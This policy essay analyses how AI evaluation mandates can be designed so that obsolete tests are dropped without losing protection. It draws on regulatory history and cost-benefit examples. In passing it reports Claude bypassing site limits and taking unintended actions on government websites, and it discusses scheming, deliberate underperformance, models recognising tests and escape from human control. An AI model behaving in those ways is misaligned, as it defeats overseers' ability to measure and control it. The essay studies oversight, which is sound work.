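Anthropic's report also shows how quickly a visible incident can lead to a demand. The day after it appeared, IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the incidents had prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was a sensible precaution, but it may make the tests less realistic, and Anthropic will need a reason to restore access once it has fixed the problem.

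AI regulation also faces strong pressure in the other direction, because the people who benefit from AI are easier to identify than the patients harmed by a slow drug approval. Koonin expects oncologists, farmers, software developers and teachers to oppose any lasting restraint on AI development, and thinks they are too numerous and vocal for a government to resist. He also says that President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 executive order to avoid hindering American leadership in AI.

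Carpenter and Ezell find no systematic evidence that regulation moves in only one direction. Their finding carries some weight because Carpenter did much of the research on the FDA's fear of visible mistakes. AI officials probably do face lopsided blame after an incident, but between incidents they may well face more pressure to loosen rules than to tighten them.

### Tests that date within months

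METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task the best models could complete had been doubling every four months, and that METR has now had to add much longer tasks. If a legislature required a test made up of 16-hour tasks when the best model could manage only one-hour tasks, models would reach 16 hours after four doublings, or 16 months at that rate. Amending a statute can easily take longer. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

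Methods for interpreting results are also immature. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the sample size and question wording made the results weak evidence of the overall risk. If specialists with access to internal data disagree about what the evidence means, a legislature is unlikely to choose the right test in advance. A regulator would also struggle to prove that an old test had become useless, which is a reason to expect the test to stay.

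AI models also change far more often than reactors. A nuclear plant with good results can go 15 years between full leak tests, but a developer that updated its model every month and had to repeat every test after each update would run each test 12 times a year. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a developer's customers can also alter a model's risks.

A test named in a statute could therefore become obsolete much faster than most nuclear requirements did. But most of the laws in force let developers choose their tests, so they can drop one without waiting for a repeal. The prediction that useless tests will stay in law is therefore convincing only for mandates that name tests.

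Some obsolete tests may cost very little to keep. Tests that a computer can run and mark will probably get cheaper as AI takes over more of the work, while trials that need expert attackers or human volunteers will probably stay expensive. Designing new tests also still depends on people. When METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A regulator could keep old tests because they are cheap and good replacements are scarce, and the main harm would be false reassurance.

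### Whether compliance displaces better work

The duties fall on a few rich companies, so a shortage of skilled people is a bigger problem than money. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Anthropic employees also spent time helping. That is not much work for a thorough outside review, but the work could add up. Suppose a developer has 40 people who can test for dangerous abilities, and each useless test occupies one of them all year. Eight such tests would take up a fifth of the team. The developer could afford to hire more people, but other laboratories and regulators would be trying to hire them too.

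A mandate can also create safety work that would not happen otherwise. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. A company with no duty to record risks therefore has a reason not to record them. If the law requires records and lets courts compare them with those of other developers, the company has a reason to look for risks and deal with them. Nobody seems to have measured whether this effect is larger than the displacement.

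The claim about large companies is partly right. Carpenter and Ezell expect big laboratories to cope best with heavy reporting duties. Companies that build products on somebody else's model may lack the staff and access to test it properly. The exemptions for small developers remove most of this disadvantage.

### Whether any of this justifies delay

Casper and colleagues think demands for more evidence often serve to postpone regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy made similar arguments in 1990. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for delay, but it doesn't show that the company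 is wrong, and many people who want stronger evidence have no stake in the industry.

Casper and colleagues' more important argument depends on the difference between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules, such as a duty to assess risks and report the results, govern how developers work. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports.

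An evaluation mandate is a process rule if it requires only testing a model and publishing the results, and a substantive rule if the model must pass before release. The argument for acting early therefore supports the testing and reporting duties in the current laws much more than it supports a government power to block a model.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing about how duties accumulate. They acknowledge that regulation can creep, but reply that policymakers would add any later rules in response to evidence. But a ratchet occurs when nobody acts on the evidence that an existing duty has become useless. They also consider the extra paperwork from a badly drawn threshold negligible compared with the risks of AI. That is probably true of one registration form, but the same reasoning would justify each of the next hundred, even if their combined burden were large.

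The ratchet argument also weakens the case for waiting to regulate AI. If accidents produce hasty rules that nobody dares to remove, a legislature that waits for an accident will write such rules in a panic. A modest mandate adopted before an accident might leave less for the legislature to add afterward.

### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company must test its product and may not sell it until the regulator approves it. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this works reasonably well for drugs because the product is easy to define and the regulator knows which firms are running trials. The likely harms, such as liver damage, are familiar and common enough to measure in large samples, and unapproved drugs are hard to sell widely.

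Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. There are no established indicators of catastrophic risk, and testers tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. Bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Regulators would also struggle to check that AI developers had tested rigorously.

Koonin goes further and thinks compulsory safety tests before release are unlikely to be effective at all, because the risks are so broad, people use models in so many ways, and the technology changes so fast. A laboratory that disliked the rules could also move abroad or publish its model. Carpenter and Ezell are more hopeful about enforcement, because training a frontier model takes enough computing power that data centre owners could notice. Koonin's example of undetectable training is a model with 70 billion parameters,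 which needs far less computing power than the largest ones. Koonin's objection will get stronger if dangerous models can be trained with little computing power.

Both works allow for some regulation of AI. Koonin would require American laboratories to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. These duties overlap with several of Casper and colleagues' measures, although Koonin warns that such duties can become "compliance theater". Carpenter and Ezell think AI could become better suited to approval as testing improves. American drug law began in 1906 with a power to remove products already on sale, added review before sale in the 1930s, and did not require companies to prove that their drugs worked until 1962.

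That gradual approach has drawbacks. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, so a regulator might not get the chance to learn from them. A regulator also has the most influence while a company is still waiting for permission, and checks after release can be weak. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

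### Regulating too early or too late

Repealing a useless test doesn't recover the months by which it delayed a medical model. A legislature that acts too late can compensate people for many of the harms it failed to prevent, but not for a catastrophe that kills them. Both mistakes are therefore partly irreversible, but the worst case of acting too late is much worse.

Suppose a mandate would cost developers $50 million a year in total. It would reduce the yearly probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by half a percentage point if the hazard is serious, and achieve nothing if the hazard is small. The legislature can adopt the mandate now, or it can wait two years, learn whether the hazard is serious, and adopt the mandate only if it is. The table compares the two options.

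| | If the hazard is serious | If the hazard is small |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, repeal after 3 years if useless | Gain of $900 million | Loss of $150 million |
| Adopt now, keep for 20 years regardless | Gain of $900 million | Loss of $1 billion |

The gain is two years of protection, worth $1 billion, minus two years of compliance costs. If the legislature can repeal the mandate after three years, adopting it now is better as long as the chance of a serious hazard is above about 14%. If the mandate will stay for 20 years regardless, the chance has to be above about 53%. A ratchet makes early regulation much harder to justify, but a legislature can respond by making the mandate easier to remove instead of postponing it.

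In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend something close to this. They want governments to avoid overregulating now while they build expertise, gain powers to collect information, and write definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, which is doubtful for the compulsory testing they propose. They also argue that the stakes are high enough that almost anything governments can do to improve the odds, even slightly, would be worth its cost, which if applied to tests would be a reason never to drop one.

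Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, which they consider the most neglected defence. If better-protected hospitals and power grids halved the damage from the catastrophe, the gain from adopting the mandate now would fall to $400 million. Adopting it now would then be justified only if the chance of a serious hazard were above 27% for a mandate that the legislature can repeal, or above 71% for one that it can't. These thresholds apply only once the defences are in place. The defences would also protect people from models that no domestic mandate covers.

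The table favors delay by assuming that the legislature will learn the truth within two years. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw in 2026. Without a duty to disclose such evidence, at least to the government, legislators could wait two years and know little more than they do now.

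## How to write an evaluation mandate that can drop tests safely

Adopting an evaluation mandate early is easier to justify if regulators can later drop the tests that turn out to be useless. Eight features would help them do so without giving up protection:

1. The statute sets out what a developer must show about safety, and guidance lists the tests.
2. Every test has a review date, but the duty to show safety does not expire.
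3. Every test serves a decision that its result could change.
4. Developers may substitute evidence that is at least as good.
5. Urgent tests take effect quickly but lapse unless the regulator confirms them.
6. Removing a test takes the same standard of evidence as adding one.
7. Developers and evaluators publish what tests cost and what they find.
8. Governments accept each other's results.

The recommendations to let urgent tests lapse, apply an equal standard of evidence and publish costs are inferences from the history of other safety rules. The other recommendations adapt proposals for AI or practices from other industries.

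### The duty and the list of tests

The statute might require a developer to show that releasing its model adds no more than a stated amount to the risk of certain catastrophes. The regulator would publish guidance listing the tests it accepts as evidence. It could then drop a test by editing the guidance, so legislators would not have to vote for a change that looks like a cut in safety.

China already separates duties from tests in much this way. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023, since updated) describes a Chinese regulation that tells providers of generative AI to prevent discrimination and other harms. A standards committee sets the test requirements. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The committee could replace these tests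 without changing the regulation. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody yet knows how the tests affect the cost or quality of AI systems.

The developer should have to prove that its model is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a disagreement between Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, and Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. If the developer has the burden of proof, it must replace the evidence lost when a test is dropped, whereas a regulator with that burden would simply have less evidence.

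The main objection is that a broadly worded duty can also go out of date. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, notes that the first draft of the European AI Act, from 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose, such as education or policing. ChatGPT, which came out later, had no single purpose, so the European Parliament had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models. It could do so only because the Act had not yet passed. A duty defined by harms, such as deaths or damage, should last longer than one defined by product type, but the legislature would still need to review it every few years.

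Schrepel also warns that rules officials can change at will threaten legal certainty. A developer might train a model for months and then find the regulator expects different evidence. The regulator can reduce this problem by changing the list on fixed dates, with notice, and by not fining developers for releases that met the guidance in force at the time.

A test could come up for review when conditions change, as well as on a set date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an auditor's findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when one no longer holds. Guidance could treat tests similarly. For example, it might list a hacking test for 18 months on the assumptions that the best models solve less than 80% of it and that nobody has leaked the answers, with an earlier review if either assumption failed. *Key Institutional Considerations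 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a related provision in an Ohio bill, which would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete.

Regulators often miss deadlines, so a mandate could make a test optional when its review is overdue. The developer could keep using the test or offer other evidence, but would still have to show that its model was safe enough. If the test expired instead, protection could disappear by accident, as it can under a sunset clause, and if it stayed compulsory, missing the review date would have no effect.

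### Connecting a test to a decision

An evaluation is easier to judge if it starts from the decision it is meant to inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) sets out four steps: identifying the decision, working out who might cause what harm, working out which abilities a model would need to help those people, and setting the level at which those abilities become dangerous. Its example is an official deciding whether to allow the release of a model that might help programmers with no security expertise attack critical infrastructure.

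Developers don't always make clear how their safety evidence affects their decisions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models were incapable of scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals). The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used this argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had written it purely as research. To prevent this, a mandate could require the developer to state before a test what it will do after each possible result.

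Some tests matter only if another test finds something. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) discusses what a company should do after testing a model with and without its safeguards.

| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Refuses dangerous requests with safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Release may be reasonable |
| No | No | Release may still be safe |
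| Yes | Yes | Restrict access, check that attackers can't get round the safeguards, and protect the model from theft |
| Yes | No | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

If a model has no dangerous ability, the refusal test barely affects the decision. A mandate could therefore require the ability test first, and the refusal test only if the first test finds a dangerous ability. This would save work without weakening protection if the ability test is reliable.

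A mandate also has to specify when developers must repeat a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they use safety buffers, choosing tests that would show a model is still a certain amount of computing power or number of months away from the dangerous level. A small update that stayed within the buffer would not need a new test.

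Some tests are useful before their results can change a decision, because they show how fast an ability is growing. Governments and developers could still run these for research, outside the compulsory list. A result that leads to closer examination also counts as changing a decision, even if it doesn't stop a release.

### What one test is worth

Suppose a test costs $5 million per model, and each model has a 2% chance of having a dangerous capability that nobody has detected. Suppose also that the test catches 60% of such cases, and that acting on the warning averts 80% of a $10 billion harm. The expected benefit is then 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.8 × $10 billion, or $96 million per model.

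The test also raises a false alarm for 5% of the models that are not dangerous, and each false alarm costs $200 million in delay and extra work. This adds 0.98 × 0.05 × $200 million, or $9.8 million, for a total cost of $14.8 million. At that cost, the test is clearly worth having.

A few years later, the regulator adds a newer test that catches most of the same models. The old test still catches 60% of dangerous models, but using both tests now catches only 5 percentage points more than using the newer test alone.

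| Millions of dollars per model | Old test alone | Old test added to the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 96 | 8 |
| Running the test | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Net value | +81.2 | −6.8 |

The old test is now worth keeping only if the average of the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities, exceeds $18.5 billion. If there is a 90% chance that the harm would be $10 billion and a 10% chance that it would be $100 billion, the average is $19 billion, so the regulator should keep the test even though the most likely harm is only $10 billion. To drop it, the regulator would need to believe that the chance of the larger harm was below about 9%.

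Someone could use this reasoning to defend any test by imagining a larger harm. The regulator can make that harder by assuming the same range of harms for every test that addresses the same danger. It should also compare the test with other uses of the same experts' time. Whatever the size of the harm, a test that raises the detection rate by 10 percentage points prevents twice as much harm as one that raises it by 5.

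Making the old test cheaper may be better than dropping it. Two thirds of its cost comes from false alarms. If an alarm led to a $20 million follow-up check instead of a $200 million delay, the total cost would fall to about $6 million, and the test would be worth keeping even if the harm it could prevent were only $10 billion. This assumes that the follow-up check rarely clears a dangerous model by mistake.

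### Adding, replacing and removing tests

The 5-point figure is the hardest to estimate in this example. Dangerous models are rare, so the regulator would wait far too long for ordinary results. Instead, it could have researchers build models with known dangerous abilities and run both tests on them, much as Britain's AI Security Institute trained models to hide their abilities.

With the other figures unchanged, the old test is worth keeping if it adds more than 9.25 percentage points to the detection rate. If the old test catches 2 models that the newer test misses in a trial of 40 artificial models, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 points, so the regulator can't tell whether to keep it. If it catches 20 such models in a trial of 400, the range narrows to about 3 to 8 points, and the regulator can drop the test. The artificial models may be easier to catch than real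 ones, so researchers should build them in several different ways.

People who want to add a test should have to produce the same kind of evidence as people who want to remove one. The calculation already accounts for the fact that a missing test could lead to deaths while a useless one wastes money, because it counts a catastrophe as $10 billion and a false alarm as $200 million. A legislature that wants to favour safety further, as British law does with its test of gross disproportion, could double the benefit in every decision. The old test would then be worth $16 million and would stay, and a proposed test with the same figures would be added. Demanding stronger proof for removals as well would count the same concern twice and bring back the ratchet.

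Developers may also want to replace a listed test with one of their own. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for information requests. A company that objects to an evaluator's request could offer an alternative, and an impartial authority would decide whether it was good enough. The European Union's Digital Services Act has a comparable procedure for companies that receive data requests.

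If developers can propose substitute tests, they may choose easier ones, or paperwork may multiply, as it did for one applicant under the new rules for small aircraft. Requiring a substitute to catch at least as many of the known dangerous models as the listed test, with no more false alarms, would help prevent easier tests. The developer should also have to choose its test before it sees how its own model performs. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plan beforehand, justify any later changes, and report planned and exploratory tests separately. To limit paperwork, the regulator could let all developers use any substitute it has already accepted.

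After a serious incident, the regulator may not have time to gather this much evidence. It could impose a new test within days, but the requirement would lapse after, say, nine months unless the regulator showed that the test met the ordinary standard. Hadfield and Clark expect high-profile accidents to create pressure for legislators to dictate more regulatory details. A temporary requirement would let officials respond to that pressure without committing developers to the test for decades.

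A good test might lapse because the regulator was busy. Even then, the developer would still have to show that its model was safe with respect to the hazard. The regulator could renew the test once if it published its reasons. Without a limit on renewals, a temporary test could easily become permanent.

### Publishing and sharing results

A regulator can't review a test without a record of what it has found. Kalkar and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the developer and the body that oversees evaluators, and giving the public a structured statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. Standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymized results pooled from many evaluations, which could show that a test no longer finds anything. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluators also disclose how much access, time, money and computing power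 they had, since a rushed evaluation that finds no problems is weak evidence of safety.

Developers should also publish what each test costs them. They have a reason to exaggerate, so along with a total in dollars they should report staff days, computing hours and days of delay, which an auditor can check. Some details of each test have to stay secret, because developers who knew exactly how it worked could train their models to pass it. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need to keep some of their methods private.

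Medical device regulators have found a way to share results without agreeing on all the rules. Clark and Hadfield describe how regulators from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union began working on a uniform system in 1992 and disbanded in 2011 without achieving one. Under a later, less ambitious programme, a manufacturer hires one approved auditor, who checks its quality management against the standards of each participating country in which it wants to sell. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the auditor's report. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This growth is strong evidence that companies liked the programme, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge how well it worked.

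AI regulators could accept the same test results and each apply their own limits on risk. A mistake by one evaluator would then mislead several governments, so they would need to check the evaluators. The device programme does this by observing some audits. Sharing results could also make tests easier to remove, because a government that showed a test was useless could give its evidence to the others.

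### Regulatory markets and lenient evaluators

Hadfield and Clark's larger proposal is a market in regulation. The government would decide what results it wanted and license several private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits, to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch between them. The regulators would design their own tests and rules, and the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the results.

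In one example, the government wants to stop frontier models from helping people make biological weapons. It announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts grants licences to companies whose methods justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists and other non-state groups produce certain toxins. The experts reassess those methods often at first and add more specific requirements as they learn.

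A market of private regulators could work against a requirement ratchet, because a regulator that drops a useless test can charge less and win customers. But it can also win customers by dropping a useful test, unless the government notices.

Credit rating agencies are the standard cautionary example. Since the 1970s, bond issuers have paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could try another. In the 2008 financial crisis, whole classes of mortgage securities suddenly fell from the top rating to junk. Clark and Hadfield blame weak oversight, including rules that protected the agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. They also cite evidence that after errors damaged Standard & Poor's reputation, the agency recovered by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft Great American AI Act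 would protect licensed AI evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which could repeat part of the mistake made with rating agencies.

Catastrophes are also too rare to reveal which evaluators are lenient. Suppose a careful evaluator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient one's clients have a 1 in 500 chance. Over 20 years, the careful evaluator would have a 98% chance of a clean record and the lenient one 96%. The government therefore has to test the evaluators directly. Kalkar and colleagues suggest copying forensic laboratories, which take proficiency tests, and hiding some of the tests among routine work. An evaluator might receive a model with a known dangerous ability without being told that it was a test.

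How the government pays evaluators can also affect how well they test. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a game-theory model of a regulatory market to warn against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would probably adjust their behaviour to how hard the regulators looked, so a regulator that invested in better tests might find little to catch and earn less. They would instead reward all regulators except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. The hidden proficiency tests would help the government identify these misses.

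Another remedy is to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators could not sell developers advice on fixing the problems they found. Brundage and colleagues list other possible funders, including insurers and business customers, but find little evidence about which arrangement works best and don't recommend one.

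Rules about staff would also help. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making people sell conflicting investments, keeping recent employees of frontier developers off evaluators' boards, and capping the share of staff who come from the industry. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in independent safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, so strict limits could leave too few qualified evaluators.

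Three states have each adopted part of a regulatory market. A California law from September 2026 lets organisations apply for official status as evaluators, but no developer has to hire one. In May 2026, Connecticut set up a voluntary pilot programme in which the state can approve up to five evaluators to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but its law doesn't create a body to license the auditors.

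For frontier models, assigned evaluators seem safer than a full market. Assignment gives up the price competition that might eliminate useless tests, so those tests would have to be dropped at review dates instead. But Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three customers would have little competition anyway, and there are only about five frontier developers. A regulatory market is more promising for products such as self-driving cars, which have more suppliers and accidents frequent enough to show whose methods work.

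### Hard cases

A hacking test that every new model gets a perfect score on can't show which models are more dangerous. If a perfect score triggers stronger safeguards, the regulator can drop the test and require those safeguards for every frontier model. A developer that thinks its model is an exception could still run the test to prove it.

Evaluators may be able to estimate a new model's ability from how it solves the old problems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) simulated this with existing models. It used only problems that the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved, and only the newer models' correct solutions. A language model judge compared pairs of solutions to predict how well each newer model would do on harder problems. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than the error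 from assuming that every new model matched the average of the earlier ones. In cybersecurity, the error roughly quadrupled when the judge could not see the models' reasoning or tool use, so evaluators would need complete transcripts.

The method also failed when the technology changed. Estimates based on models from late 2024 were too low for the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025. A regulator could use the method to choose which models need a harder test, but shouldn't use it to declare a model safe.

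When every model passes a test because it behaves safely, the test itself may be why developers make their models safe. The regulator could then test a random quarter of models, selecting them only after the developer has finished training, so that no developer could count on being skipped. In the example, this would cut the average cost from $14.8 million to $3.7 million per model. If dangerous models reappeared, the regulator would miss some at first, but it could resume testing every model as soon as it found one.

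The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models' ability to recognise tests as a growing problem. Regulators should usually keep a test that models can recognise, because it can still be worth running if it catches only half as many dangerous models as before. But the developer should have to support a pass with evidence that doesn't depend on the model behaving in the test as it would in use.

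*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) takes this approach in a safety case for an AI agent. The agent might underperform on purpose, so the safety case relies on inspecting the code it writes and on physical safeguards that work regardless of its ability. The safety case still assumes that people follow the workplace rules, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse. A more capable agent might also write harmful code that the inspection misses.

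For some hazards, such as a model escaping human control, researchers may have no test they trust. A mandate consisting only of tests would then require nothing for those hazards, or officials might add a poor test to show they were doing something. Under a duty to show safety, the developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as strict limits on what the model can access and close monitoring of what it does. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to disclose when no valid method exists. Evaluators could also report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer would gain nothing by withholding information. Part of the common fund would pay for developing new methods.

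The regulator still has to decide what to do when the evidence is insufficient. Blocking release every time might keep out every frontier model, but the duty would have no effect if the regulator never did so. For many hazards, the developer could release the model to a small group first and expand access if monitoring found no serious problems. This would not work for a catastrophe that a few users could cause, or that could happen before release. For those hazards, the legislature has to decide how much unmeasured risk to accept.

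A developer may also ask the regulator to remove a test that keeps delaying its models. The developer might be right, and it may be the only party with a strong reason to ask, but it will choose evidence that supports its request. For instance, it might report that the test has raised five alarms, all of them false. In the example, the test raises about 4.9 false alarms and 1.2 true ones for every 100 models, so about 80% of its alarms are false even when it prevents $96 million of harm per model. The chance that its first five alarms would all be false is about one in three. Instead of relying on the developer's count, the regulator should ask how the test performs on the known dangerous models, and get the answer from an evaluator the developer did not choose.

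A company's own policy may require less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy for coding models under which the developer may change its benchmarks, and may raise its danger threshold if public evidence suggests this is safe. The board of directors must approve such a change, with input from outside advisers, but the board has a financial interest in releasing the model.

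A developer could ask the regulator to drop a test after getting a bad result, so the test should continue to apply to any model the developer has already started testing, even if the regulator later drops it. If the developer's real complaint is the cost of false alarms, a cheaper follow-up check might solve the problem without removing the test.
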